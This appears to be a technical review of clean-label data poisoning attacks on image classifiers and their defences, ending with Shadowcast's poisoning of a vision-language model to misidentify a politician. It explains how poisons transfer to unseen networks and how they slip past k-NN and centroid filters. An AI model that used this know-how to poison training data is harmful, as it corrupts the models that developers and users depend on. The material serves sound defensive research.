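| One ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 16% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| 18 networks, same pre-training images | Eight networks | 37% after 800 rounds | Aghakhani and colleagues |
| 18 networks, same pre-training images | Eight networks | Near or above 50% on most, after up to 4,000 rounds | Zhu and colleagues |
| 18 networks, no pre-training images in common | Eight networks | 20–25% | Aghakhani and colleagues |

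The comparison is approximate because Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the classes at random, while the others used frogs and ships, and because the victims' training schedules differed. The choice of classes matters little here, since the attack succeeded in 83% of trials when Schwarzschild and colleagues used frogs and ships with the shared extractor.

The attacker loses 72 points by using a single other network in place of the victim's. Eighteen surrogates trained on the victim's own pre-training images recover about 30% to 50% of that loss, while surrogates trained without those images recover very little. A collection of similar extractors can therefore partly replace the shared one, but how well it does so depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the victim's pre-training.

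The substitute also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train 18 networks and run every step of the optimisation through all of them. An attacker who can download the victim's extractor needs only that one file. Even the least informed attacker in these experiments had surrogates trained on the same image collection as the victim's extractor, so the success rates are weak evidence about a victim whose extractor was trained on a different collection.

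## Experiments in which the victim retrains the extractor

A victim can retrain the extractor by fine-tuning it end to end or by training from scratch. The results differ considerably between the two, but an attack can succeed in either case.

### Fine-tuning on 500 images

Zhu et al. and Aghakhani et al. attacked fine-tuned victims in nearly the same set-up they used for victims with frozen extractors, with five altered ship images among 500 images. They used 12 surrogates, three from each of four architectures. Four victims had those architectures but different weights, and four had architectures that no surrogate had.

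The convex polytope attack succeeded on roughly half of the target frog images when victims kept their feature extractors frozen. Aghakhani and colleagues report that it succeeded less than 5% of the time when victims fine-tuned the whole network. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of freezing, because the attacker lacked the victim's weights in both cases.

Comparing the frozen and fine-tuned victims does not isolate the effect of retraining the extractor. The attacker had 18 surrogates against the frozen victims, and the fine-tuned victims used a learning rate a thousand times smaller. A head that learns so slowly might respond less to five poisons even if the extractor stayed fixed. This is less likely because Zhu and colleagues chose both rates so that the victims would overfit their 500 images. Training only a victim's head at the lower rate would show whether the learning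 rate has this effect.

The attack never succeeded against ResNet50, although the surrogates included that architecture, and it did best against ResNet18, which they did not include. Zhu and colleagues explain this by how well each network generalises. All the poisons come from one class, so a network that generalises well can still learn to tell ships from frogs and classify the target correctly. With a frozen extractor, they had found that victims which generalise well are more vulnerable. The two findings are compatible because the surrogates can predict the features of a network that generalises well, but training its extractor can also counteract the poisons.

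### Matching the target at several depths

To attack fine-tuned victims, Zhu and colleagues applied the polytope condition at several depths of each surrogate. They cut each network into blocks at its pooling layers and treated the output of every block as a set of features. Write φ<sub>i,l</sub>(*x*) for the output of surrogate *i* after block *l*. The bullseye version of the objective, which Aghakhani and colleagues added later, is then

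Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖φ<sub>i,l</sub>(*t*) − (1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>i,l</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>)‖² / ‖φ<sub>i,l</sub>(*t*)‖².

The convex polytope version has adjustable weights in place of 1/*k*.

Zhu and colleagues expect this to help for two reasons. A classifier built on shallow features generalises worse than one built on the full network, so the target is more likely to fall outside its own class. The shallow parts of the network also act as extra surrogates, which makes the poisons less dependent on any one network.

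A third reason follows from the averaging step in the proof of Proposition 1. Suppose the poisons' average matches the target at the output of some block. The next layer starts with a linear operation, which maps the average of its inputs to the average of its outputs. However much training changes that operation's weights, the target will still equal the poisons' average just after it. The match can break at the non-linear step that follows, or because training has changed the earlier layers, which make up the whole extractor if the attacker matches only the last layer.

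Matching the target in shallow layers is hard. In the ResNet-18 variant commonly used for CIFAR-10, the first group of blocks outputs 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers. Five poisons have only 15,360 pixel values in total, and the cap limits how much each value can change. The attacker can therefore bring the poisons' average features closer to the target's at that depth but can't expect to match them exactly.

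Even so, Zhu and colleagues report that the multi-layer attack had success rates above 60% on all four gray-box victims. That is higher than the last-layer attack achieved on most frozen victims, so retraining the extractor is not a defence in itself. The frozen victims faced only the last-layer attack, so this comparison doesn't show that fine-tuned victims are easier to poison.

After 1,500 rounds, bullseye's multi-layer form beat convex polytope's by an average of 18.25 percentage points over the eight victims. The often-quoted margin of 26.75 points is for the BP-3x variant. Some of bullseye's advantage may come from needing fewer rounds, since Zhu and colleagues had allowed convex polytope up to 4,000. The 1,500 rounds took 1,180 minutes for convex polytope, 15 for basic bullseye and 98 for BP-3x.

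The exception was GoogLeNet, which was not among the attacker's surrogates. Convex polytope hardly transferred to it, and bullseye did little better. Both research groups attribute this to GoogLeNet's unusual design. That may be right, but the other three unseen architectures also differed from the surrogates, and on those bullseye gained about 18 points and BP-3x about 24. Nobody has shown which part of GoogLeNet's design is responsible.

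Aghakhani and colleagues also ran their car experiment on victims who fine-tuned end to end. Poisons built around a single view succeeded on 51% of the other views with bullseye and 34% with convex polytope. Building the poisons around five views raised the success rate of BP-3x by 12 percentage points. An arrangement of poisons that still works after fine-tuning can thus also tolerate some variation in the target, at least with a perturbation budget of a tenth of the brightness range.

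### Collision with overlays, repeated on other networks

All those victims started from weights the attacker had never seen. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier studied victims that start from the attacker's own network, and found that feature collision required a faint overlay of the target on every poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated that attack with 50 poisons and a 30% overlay, then changed one thing at a time. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

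| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, classes drawn at random | 92% |
| AlexNet, planes to be labelled frogs | 80% |
| AlexNet pre-trained with normalised, cropped and mirrored images, Adam | 42% |
| The same, with stochastic gradient descent | 51% |
| ResNet-18 in place of AlexNet | 4% |
| Poisons built on AlexNet, victim a ResNet-18 | 4% |
| AlexNet, pixel changes capped at 8 steps out of 255 | 7% |
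| AlexNet, target photograph mirrored | 7% |

The 92% is well above the 53% that Shafahi and colleagues reported for randomly chosen planes. The choice of classes explains part of the gap, since the re-run reached only 80% on planes and frogs. The victims also trained for 20 epochs instead of 10, which gave the poisons more time to move the target across the decision boundary.

Schwarzschild and colleagues list the two rows with a ResNet-18 victim as separate tests. In the first, the attacker apparently built the poisons on ResNet-18 as well. The conditions evidently differed, because a backdoor attack succeeded 18% of the time in the first test and 2% in the second. If the first test did use poisons built on ResNet-18, its victim starts with the attacker's extractor and then updates it, as the AlexNet victim in the top row does. The feature-collision attack succeeded 92% of the time against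 the AlexNet victim and 4% against the ResNet-18 victim.

Sharing the starting weights is therefore not enough when the victim goes on to update them. Accuracy may partly explain why the two networks differ, given what Zhu and colleagues say about generalisation. The plain AlexNet classified 74% of test images correctly, and the two better-trained versions, at 82% and 86%, were harder to attack. Something about the architecture must matter too, because the attack succeeded 51% of the time on the best AlexNet but only 4% on the ResNet-18, whose accuracy was barely higher at 87%. ResNet-18 is much deeper, so training has more layers in which to correct a poison, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of the other differences.

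The fine-tuning in these tests was very gentle. The network had already fitted the same 50,000 images, so nearly all the remaining error came from the poisons. The learning rate was the lowest used in pre-training. (The appendix gives 0.00015625, but the formula beside it, 0.001 × 0.5⁶, gives a tenth of that, which is close to the rate Shafahi and colleagues used.) The features of ordinary images probably hardly changed, so one might expect such a victim to behave like one with a frozen extractor.

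Poisons can fail even when fine-tuning barely moves the features of ordinary images. When pixel changes were capped at 8 of 255 intensity steps, which leaves room for a target overlay of only about 3%, success against victims that retrain the extractor fell from 92% to 7%. The same cap lowered convex polytope's success against a frozen ResNet-18 only from 88% to 80%. A small update to the extractor can undo a collision made of small pixel changes while leaving ordinary images about where they were. Whether poisons survive therefore depends more on whether the target moves with them than on how far the features move overall. This explanation is inferred from success rates, since the tests did not track the features.

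Attack success fell to 7% when the target photograph was mirrored, which supports this explanation. Mirroring shifts the photograph's features and also destroys its pixel-by-pixel overlap with the faint copies of it in the poisons. In the simple linear model of feature drift, the poisons exert no pull on a target without that overlap. Against a frozen extractor, where mirroring could weaken the attack only by shifting the features, it cut convex polytope's success from 88% to 40%. The attacks differ, so the comparison is loose, but its direction fits the explanation.

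Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisons at 1% of it. Feature collision's success rate against the fine-tuned AlexNet rose from 46% with 5 poisons among 500 images to 78% with 500 among 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate against a frozen extractor fell from 100% to 26%. We would expect the rise if the overlays' effects add up, because more poisons would then pull harder on the target. But 50 poisons among 50,000 images had succeeded 92% of the time, more often than 500 did. Each test had only about 50 trials, but the difference seems too large to be noise, and it has no obvious explanation.

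### Training from scratch on CIFAR-10

The benchmark's other victims start from random weights and train on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. The attacker alters 500 of these images by at most 8 steps per pixel. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of three architectures. The attacker always used a ResNet-18, so only the ResNet-18 victims matched the architecture of the attacker's model.

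| Victim | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 45% |
| MobileNetV2 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| VGG11 | 3% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Average | 1.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 26% |

Some successes would occur without any attack. A fully trained ResNet-18 misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. If those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a random target would receive the attacker's label about 0.6% of the time, or about twice in 300 trials. Convex polytope succeeded twice, feature collision four times and bullseye polytope seven times. Bullseye polytope may have had a small real effect, but there is no sign of one for the other two attacks.

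Huang and colleagues got a similar result when they tried collision poisons on networks trained from scratch. The poisons never caused a bird to be classified as a dog, however many the researchers used.

Gradient matching, shown in the last column, altered the same number of images under the same cap and succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18. A few hundred altered images can therefore harm a network that learns its features from the poisoned data, which suggests that training from scratch defeats feature collision specifically rather than poisoning in general.

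Poisoning still works better when the surrogate resembles the victim. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on the attacker's architecture but 8% of the time on VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues built the poisons on six networks, two from each of the three architectures, success on VGG11 rose to 35% and the average rose to about 41%.

### What MetaPoison and gradient matching optimise

Both attacks that succeed from scratch take the victim's training into account, which the three feature-space attacks do not.

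The two training steps that MetaPoison simulates start from a surrogate's weights θ₀ and use a mixture of clean images and poisons:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇*L*<sub>train</sub>(θ₀), θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇*L*<sub>train</sub>(θ₁).

The attacker then changes the poisons' pixels so that the network with weights θ₂ comes closer to mislabelling the target. Between changes, each of the 24 surrogates trains for another epoch on clean data, restarting from random weights when it reaches its last epoch. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with a single surrogate overfitted to that network at that point in its training and did not work on new networks.

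Gradient matching skips the simulated steps. It aligns the poisons' summed gradient *g*<sub>p</sub> with *g*<sub>t</sub>, the gradient of the frog labelled "ship", by minimising

1 − *g*<sub>t</sub> · *g*<sub>p</sub> / (‖*g*<sub>t</sub>‖‖*g*<sub>p</sub>‖).

This works because a training step of size η along a gradient *g* changes the loss on the mislabelled frog by approximately −η *g* · *g*<sub>t</sub>, so the loss falls whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients do so at nearly every step, and the steps are small enough, training ends at a stationary point of the attacker's loss. The attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of weights, those of a finished clean network, which doesn't guarantee alignment during the rest of training, but in their measurements the alignment did carry over.

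The multi-layer polytope partly achieves this. The gradient for a layer's weights depends on that layer's inputs, so poisons whose average matches the target at several depths will tend to produce gradients more like the target's at those depths. This similarity is a by-product of the polytope objective, whereas gradient matching optimizes for it directly.

MetaPoison does much better than feature collision. In the fine-tuning set-up of Shafahi and colleagues, it needed no overlay and reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. When the victim trained from scratch, 500 poisons succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. These poisons also had a slight colour shift in addition to changes within the usual cap of 8 steps, and the victims did not crop or mirror their images by default. Poisons built on a ResNet20 worked more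 than 70% of the time on two other architectures. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to a Google service that trains a classifier by an undisclosed method, and the attack succeeded in more than 15% of cases with 250 poisons.

Geiping and colleagues put the computation MetaPoison needs at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues give a modest count of passes per poison, but that count leaves out the clean images that the simulated training steps also have to process. Gradient matching needs a single trained network and about as much time as one epoch.

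Data augmentation, the random cropping and mirroring of training images, weakens gradient matching. In one test on ResNet-18, the attack succeeded every time when the victim did not augment and 32.5% of the time when the victim did. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker also randomly cropped and mirrored images while building the poisons.

Xu and colleagues have since tested gradient matching on a larger scale. They targeted 100 plane images, ran a separate attack for each of the nine wrong labels, and tested each of the 900 attacks on eight newly trained ResNet-18 networks. The average success rate was 79%, well above the benchmark's 45% on the same architecture, though the targets and training schedules differed. Results varied widely between attacks. About 59% succeeded on all eight networks, while about 17% succeeded on at most three. A success rate measured on a few dozen random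 targets therefore depends a good deal on which targets were chosen.

### The same pipeline with a different objective

The attacks in the benchmark differ in more than their objectives. Gradient matching, for example, restarts its search eight times and accounts for augmentation. Steps like these, rather than the matching of gradients, might explain its lead.

To isolate the effect of the objective, Geiping and colleagues kept the rest of their pipeline the same, with one surrogate, the same augmentation and 1% of the data poisoned, and substituted the objective of feature collision or Bullseye Polytope. The victims were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

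| Objective | Six-layer network, cap of 32 steps | ResNet-18, cap of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |

Each figure is an average over ten targets, with eight victims per target. On ResNet-18, bullseye succeeded in three of 80 runs and collision in one, even though the poisons had twice the benchmark's perturbation budget and every advantage the pipeline could provide. This is the best evidence that the objective itself is at fault in a modern network.

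Surprisingly, Bullseye came within eight points of gradient matching in the left-hand column, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. A network trained from scratch can evidently be vulnerable to an attack that uses only a surrogate's final features.

Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to depth. A shallow network may well learn much the same features each time it trains, so a collision built in one copy would hold in the next. But the columns also differ in the cap on pixel changes. A cap of 32 steps allows changes of an eighth of the brightness range, and feature collision tends to draw a visible copy of the target into the poison when it is pushed hard. Such a copy would be useful against any network because it doesn't rely on one extractor's quirks.

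Depth probably isn't the whole explanation, because collision scored zero in Huang and colleagues' standard setup, which also used a six-layer network and had a cap of 8 steps. Their pipeline differed in other ways too, so this isn't proof. Running the shallow network with a cap of 16, or ResNet-18 with a cap of 32, would separate the effect of depth from that of the cap.

### The TinyImageNet exception

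One result in the benchmark does not fit the pattern. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained VGG16 networks from scratch on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, with 250 poisons. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials, gradient matching in 32%, feature collision in 4%, and convex polytope in none.

Aghakhani and colleagues report that their bullseye attack beat the runner-up by 12 percentage points. That difference is 11 successes against eight in 25 trials each, which is too few trials to rank the two attacks. A 95% confidence interval for bullseye's success rate runs from about 24% to 65%.

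That interval is still far above zero. A clean VGG16 misclassifies about 41% of TinyImageNet test images, but those errors are spread over 199 wrong labels, so a target would receive the attacker's label by accident in about one of every 500 trials. Bullseye's lead over collision is also unlikely to be chance. If the two attacks were equally effective, bullseye would account for at least 11 of their 12 successes only about once in a thousand times. Bullseye therefore did work against victims trained from scratch here, and that success needs an explanation.

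Using the same architecture as the victim is not enough for the attack to succeed. The attacker's surrogate and the victim were both VGG16s in one experiment, whereas two of the three CIFAR-10 victims had architectures the attacker had not used. The attacker had used the third architecture, ResNet-18, but bullseye still scored only 3% on that victim.

The share of the base class that was poisoned is a better candidate explanation. The 250 poisons on TinyImageNet were 0.25% of the training data, a smaller share than on CIFAR-10. But they were half of the base class, which has only 500 images, while the 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 were a tenth of theirs. When half the class is poisoned, the network has fewer clean examples to counteract the poisons. Gradient matching's results on ImageNet fit this explanation. It succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the data poisoned, which is also roughly half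 a class, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes of about 1,300 images each. However, gradient matching did no better on TinyImageNet than on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which counts against the explanation. Nobody has tested it by varying the number of poisons on TinyImageNet.

Another possibility is that the victims were weak classifiers. With a test accuracy of 59%, a clean VGG16 would misclassify about four in ten randomly chosen targets. For those targets, the attacker only needs to make the intended wrong label the top prediction, without overturning a correct one. Xu and colleagues showed that gradient matching on CIFAR-10 works more easily on uncertain targets, and the same could hold for bullseye. An easy test would be to sort the 25 trials by whether a clean network had classified the target correctly.

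Aghakhani and colleagues mention the higher dimension of TinyImageNet. Its images are 64×64 pixels, so the attacker can adjust four times as many pixel values as in CIFAR-10 under the same cap. This too is untested, and so is the idea that VGG16 is an easy victim in its own right. The benchmark has no ResNet trained from scratch on TinyImageNet and no VGG surrogate for the VGG victims on CIFAR-10.

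All of these conditions applied equally to collision and convex polytope, which failed, so they may explain why the victims were vulnerable but not why only bullseye succeeded. A possible reason is the way a head learns. Each poison changes the head's weights in proportion to its own features, and training counts every poison equally. If the network assigns the poisons similar probabilities, their combined effect is close to that of a single image with their average features. Bullseye matches that average to the target's features, so the poisons together affect the head much like a mislabelled copy of the target. Convex polytope matches a weighted average instead, in which a few poisons may count for most of the total. Collision would have the same effect as bullseye if each poison reached the target's features, but under a cap of 8 steps many probably don't, and their errors need not cancel.

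If this account is right, bullseye is gradient matching restricted to the last layer. The attack would still need the victim's new features to resemble the surrogate's closely enough for the average to land near the target, and the account doesn't explain why they would on TinyImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Measuring the residual in the trained VGG16 networks would show whether the features were similar enough.

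## What filters that inspect features reveal

Direct measurements of where poisons land in a victim's own features are scarce, but tests of defences provide indirect evidence. Some defences drop training images whose features don't fit their labels, so a poison they catch probably lies away from other images with its label.

### Two ways to look for a misplaced image

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Peri, Gupta and colleagues tested two filters that inspect features. In both, the victim first computes the features of every training image.

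With the *deep k-nearest-neighbour filter* (k-NN), the victim finds the *k* training images closest to a given image in feature space and counts their labels. The victim keeps the image if its own label is the most common or tied for most common, and drops it otherwise. With the *centroid filter*, the victim averages the features of each class and drops a fixed share of the class, starting with the images farthest from the average.

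If a collision carries over to the victim's features, the altered ship lies next to the target frog. Most of the images around it are then clean frogs, so the vote goes against its label, "ship". With *n* poisons, the votes for "ship" come mainly from the other *n* − 1, which can't form a majority among more than 2*n* neighbours. They could still be the largest group if the other votes were split among several classes, but Peri and colleagues found that a neighbourhood usually contains only two classes.

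The poisons that form a polytope around the target do not all have to lie near it, so the filter might miss some of them, but it should not miss them all. If a hyperplane separates the target from the ordinary ships, at least one poison must be on the target's side, because otherwise the poisons' whole convex hull, which contains the target, would be on the ships' side.

### Where the poisons lie in a frozen network

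Peri and colleagues first tested feature collision in the AlexNet set-up of Shafahi and colleagues, with overlays and 50 poisons per target. They ran the filters before fine-tuning, on features from the same network the attacker had used. With *k* = 5,000, the k-NN filter removed 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. Since the poisons were built to collide in those features, this mostly confirms that the attacker's optimisation had worked.

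The convex polytope test is more informative, because the attacker did not have the victims' weights. It followed Zhu and colleagues' frozen-extractor experiment, with five altered ships among 500 images and eight victim architectures. With *k* = 50, the filter removed all 510 poisons in 102 successful attacks, along with 4.3% of the clean images. When Peri and colleagues dropped a random tenth of the data as a control, they removed only 47 poisons but stopped a third of the attacks, so some attacks fail after any small change to the training set. The number of poisons caught is therefore better evidence of where they lie in feature space than the number of attacks stopped.

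Those tests included only attacks that had worked. Aghakhani and colleagues ran both filters on all their attacks, using 50 targets and the same eight frozen victims. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded after k-NN filtering.

| Neighbours (*k*) | Convex polytope, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex polytope, 10 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.25% | 42.5% | 51.25% | 57.75% |
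| 1 | 6.75% | 20.5% | 14% | 49.25% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0% | 2.25% | 26.5% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.25% |

With five poisons and *k* = 10, the filter removed about 26 of the 500 images. On average, 4.97 of these were bullseye poisons and the other 21 were clean. The filter removed over 99% of the poisons but only about 4% of the clean images.

At *k* = 1, the filter caught 64% of bullseye poisons and 86% of convex polytope poisons. The nearest neighbour of each bullseye poison it missed was probably another poison, because a larger *k* would not have exposed these poisons if they had been among ordinary ships. This would mean that bullseye poisons stay close together even in a network the attacker has never seen.

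More than half of the five-poison bullseye attacks had failed without any filter, yet nearly all their poisons were out of place too. So when an attack fails on an unseen extractor, its poisons have usually still left the ships. This fits the finding that clean frogs near the target cause most failures. Leaving the ships seems to be necessary for an attack on a frozen victim to succeed, but it isn't enough.

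The centroid filter gives the same result. When Aghakhani and colleagues dropped only the farthest image from each class, the image dropped from the ship class was almost always a poison. Dropping five per class removed an average of 4.96 of the five bullseye poisons and cut the attack's success rate to 0.25%. But this also removed 45 clean images, because the victim doesn't know which class contains the poisons and has to prune all ten.

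De Gaspari and colleagues connect the location of poisons to their harm more directly. They used a frozen ResNet-18 that the attacker knew, described each image by the mean and variance of its signals at many depths of the network, and separated the poisons that had affected the trained model from those that had not. The ineffective poisons overlapped with clean ships, while the effective ones lay almost entirely among frogs. This description covers the whole depth of the network rather than the final features alone, but it supports the same conclusion as the filters, that the harmful poisons in a frozen victim lie among images of the wrong class in the victim's own feature space.

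### When the poisons win the vote

A poison whose features lie among those of another class can still pass the k-NN filter if enough other poisons surround it. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons went undetected when they outnumbered the training images of the target's class. For example, if 25 poisons surround a target frog and the training set has only 20 frogs, each poison has 24 other poisons nearby, and frogs can't outnumber them among its neighbors at any *k*.

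Too large a *k* can also make the filter less reliable. Peri and colleagues reduced the number of frogs while keeping 50 images in every other class and setting *k* to 100. The filter became less reliable once there were fewer than about 35 frogs. A neighbourhood of 100 images can include every frog as well as ordinary ships, which vote for the poison's label. Copying the frog images to match the size of the other classes restored nearly perfect protection. Peri and colleagues recommend a *k* between one and two times the size of the largest class.

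The same weakness probably explains a poor result for the k-NN filter in tests by De Gaspari and colleagues. Their poisons made up 14% of a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class, which implies at least 70 poisons compared with 50 frog images. Among attacks that had worked without a defence, the filter let through 66% of the bullseye attacks but only 8% of the collision attacks. In their plots the collision poisons were more scattered, so each would have had fewer other poisons nearby.

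Their own filter drops an image if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's. It let through only 4% of the bullseye attacks and 3% of the collision attacks. Extra poisons can shift the ships' average but not the frogs', so they cannot get through by outnumbering the frogs. The poisons' features were still closer to the wrong class, and the k-NN filter had missed them because it counts neighbors' labels.

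Geiping and colleagues placed 500 bullseye poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained only the head of a ResNet-18. The attack still succeeded in 75% of trials after k-NN filtering, which seems harder to explain because the target's class had 5,000 images, ten times the number of poisons. Two other filters, which check each class for a separate cluster or an unusual direction of variation, stopped the attack every time, so the poisons were easy to tell from the rest of their class.

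The choice of *k* may be the cause. Geiping and colleagues gave the filter the true number of poisons and an "overestimation factor" of 2, which suggests *k* = 1,000. Each poison could then have 499 other poisons among its 1,000 neighbours, and a couple of ordinary ship images would be enough to keep the filter from removing it. Peri and colleagues' recommendation would have set *k* to at least 5,000.

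The centroid filter works poorly against large numbers of poisons for a different reason. With 25 poisons among the 50 ships, Aghakhani and colleagues had to drop 40% of the dataset to reduce bullseye's success rate from 75% to 70%. When half the class is poisoned, its average lies roughly midway between the poisons and the ordinary ships, so distance from the average no longer distinguishes them. Dropping clean images also gives the remaining poisons more influence on the head.

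Both filters rely on the target resembling some class in the training set. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried to get flowers classified as ships, although none of the ten classes contains flowers. With *k* = 50, the filter completely stopped the attack for an ordinary CIFAR-10 target, but the flower attack still succeeded in 66% of trials. Stopping the flower attack took a *k* above 150, which removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

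Those figures imply about 25 poisons. Each would have the other 24 close by, so at *k* = 50 the remaining 26 votes would have to go almost entirely to one class to outnumber them. They do when the target is a frog, because the other neighbours are frogs. There is no flower class, so when the target is a flower those votes are likely to be split, and the filter would probably miss the poisons even though they have moved away from the ships in feature space.

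### Changing the extractor instead of the data

If the harm comes from the poisons' position in feature space, an extractor that is harder to fool should also prevent it, without removing any images. Peri and colleagues tested extractors trained with standard adversarial training, which stopped 98.6% of previously successful convex polytope attacks but lowered average test accuracy from about 94% to 85%. Some of the protection may have come from mismatched extractors, since the attacker had built the poisons on ordinary networks.

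Geiping and colleagues removed that advantage by giving the attacker the hardened extractor's exact weights. Their defence is the adversarial training against poisons described earlier, in which the network trains on fresh poisons with correct labels. In the main version, about 75% of each batch, chosen at random, serves as stand-in poisons and the rest as targets. Five optimisation steps alter the stand-in poisons before each network update.

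The attacks below used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed each pixel by at most 16 steps. The defence stayed active while the victim trained on the poisoned data.

| Attack | What the victim trained | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Head only | 100% | 15% |
| Bullseye polytope | Head only | 100% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | Whole network | 80% | 0% |

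The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 90% to 40% in a separate set-up with an extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100. The 40% figure has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The defence works only when applied strongly. With a frozen extractor, the bullseye attack still succeeded in 90% of trials when a quarter of each batch served as simulated poisons, and in 70% when half did. The strongest version of the defence lowered test accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6%.

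Most of the protection comes from the features, since hardening the extractor alone cut bullseye's success rate to 20%. In the plots by Geiping and colleagues, a few poisons still come close to the target, but the defended model assigns them to the target's class despite their labels. It thus treats them as mislabelled frogs and doesn't move its boundary to fit them.

The results without the defence also help separate the effect of sharing an extractor from the effect of freezing it. In both bullseye experiments, the victim started from the attacker's network and attached a new head. The attack succeeded in every trial when the extractor was frozen and in 80% when the whole network was trained. This 20-point drop is much smaller than the 75 points that bullseye lost in the benchmark when the victim froze a ResNet-18 with different weights.

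However, fine-tuning used a much lower learning rate than pre-training, and the network had already learned the same ten classes, so its features may hardly have changed. With 20 trials per setting, the 20-point gap could also be partly chance. Still, a shared extractor doesn't have to be strictly frozen for bullseye to work.

### When the network is still learning

When the extractor is frozen, a filter inspects the same features that the head will train on. If the victim also trains the extractor, the features change during training, and the filter inspects them at only one stage.

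When feature collision is followed by gentle fine-tuning, the features from before fine-tuning can be enough to detect the poisons. In tests by Peri and colleagues, the k-NN filter stopped every attack on AlexNet, even though fine-tuning then updated all the network's layers. Features computed after training would probably have been less useful, since retraining can move a poison's features back to its own class.

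Huang and colleagues suggest that neighbourhood tests may work less well against MetaPoison, whose images need not lie among the target's class even before fine-tuning. They did not test this.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on gradient-matching poisons in networks trained from scratch. The poisons' features were distributed much like those of clean images. Dropping 500 suspicious images removed 248 poisons on average, while dropping 500 at random would have removed 200. The 2,000 poisons made up 40% of their class, which would weaken any filter based on the class average. But the attack worked without placing its poisons near the target in feature space, whereas a collision attack on a frozen extractor has to place them there.

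Freezing the feature extractor can make backdoor attacks harder to detect. In *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images were harder to separate when only a three-layer head was trained on them than when the full network was. This is probably because many backdoor images stand out only after the network has learned to respond to the trigger. A collision poison is already out of place in feature space before the victim's training begins, because the attacker put it there.

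Other methods may still detect poisons that a neighbourhood test would miss. Han and colleagues classify images by their similarity, in a learned feature space, to a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and kept the success rates of collision, bullseye and gradient matching to at most 5%. It did less well against bullseye on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons and reduced the success rate from 30% to 10%. Having known poisons for comparison helps considerably, because the defender no longer has to assume that a poison will look out of place among its neighbours.

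## Present-day models that share frozen encoders

In the classic experiments, the extractor was a small AlexNet or ResNet, and the researchers decided whether to freeze it. Current image systems often start from a much larger extractor, usually called an *encoder*, that another organisation trained and published. Feature collision is most likely to work when the attacker can download this encoder and the victim leaves it unchanged during training.

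### Where developers freeze encoders

The simplest case is still a linear head on a frozen encoder. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, describe this as increasingly common. They used *self-supervised* encoders, which learn from unlabelled images by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph. One was a published ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 1,000 epochs. With the encoder frozen and a new linear head, it classified 93.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about two percentage points below the 95.1% it reached when they updated the whole network.

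A *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images in text, usually joins an image encoder to a language model. Many use a CLIP-type encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Developers then train the combined model on example questions and answers. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they typically freeze the image encoder at this stage and update the language model or the layers that connect the two.

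Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate images from text, contain an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, and its decoder turns such an array back into an image. Developers normally train the autoencoder first, then freeze it while they train the network that generates new arrays.

Many developers then tune the generator to people's preferences with a *reward model*, which learns to score images from people's choices between pairs of them. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) says that most reward models for image generators use frozen or partly frozen encoders, such as CLIP. Its survey of 14 generators found that none released before May 2025 had reported such tuning, while every one released since August 2025 with a public technical report had.

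Some developers of vision-language models freeze the encoder for only part of training. Companies with closed models keep their encoders secret, so an attacker can't compute the features directly. It is hard to say how many deployed systems have a public, frozen encoder, because developers often don't publish such details. For example, Duan and colleagues couldn't establish whether four of their 14 generators had been preference-tuned.

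A public encoder helps attackers even without poisoning. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can craft altered images with an open encoder and use them against any system that relies on it. In that attack the model is already trained, so the encoder can't change.

### Shadowcast and vision-language models

In one Shadowcast experiment, the attacker wants LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, to identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker starts with photographs of Biden and changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, so that each photograph's features approach those of a photograph of Trump. The attacker then pairs each altered photograph with a description that names Biden, so the picture and text still match to a person.

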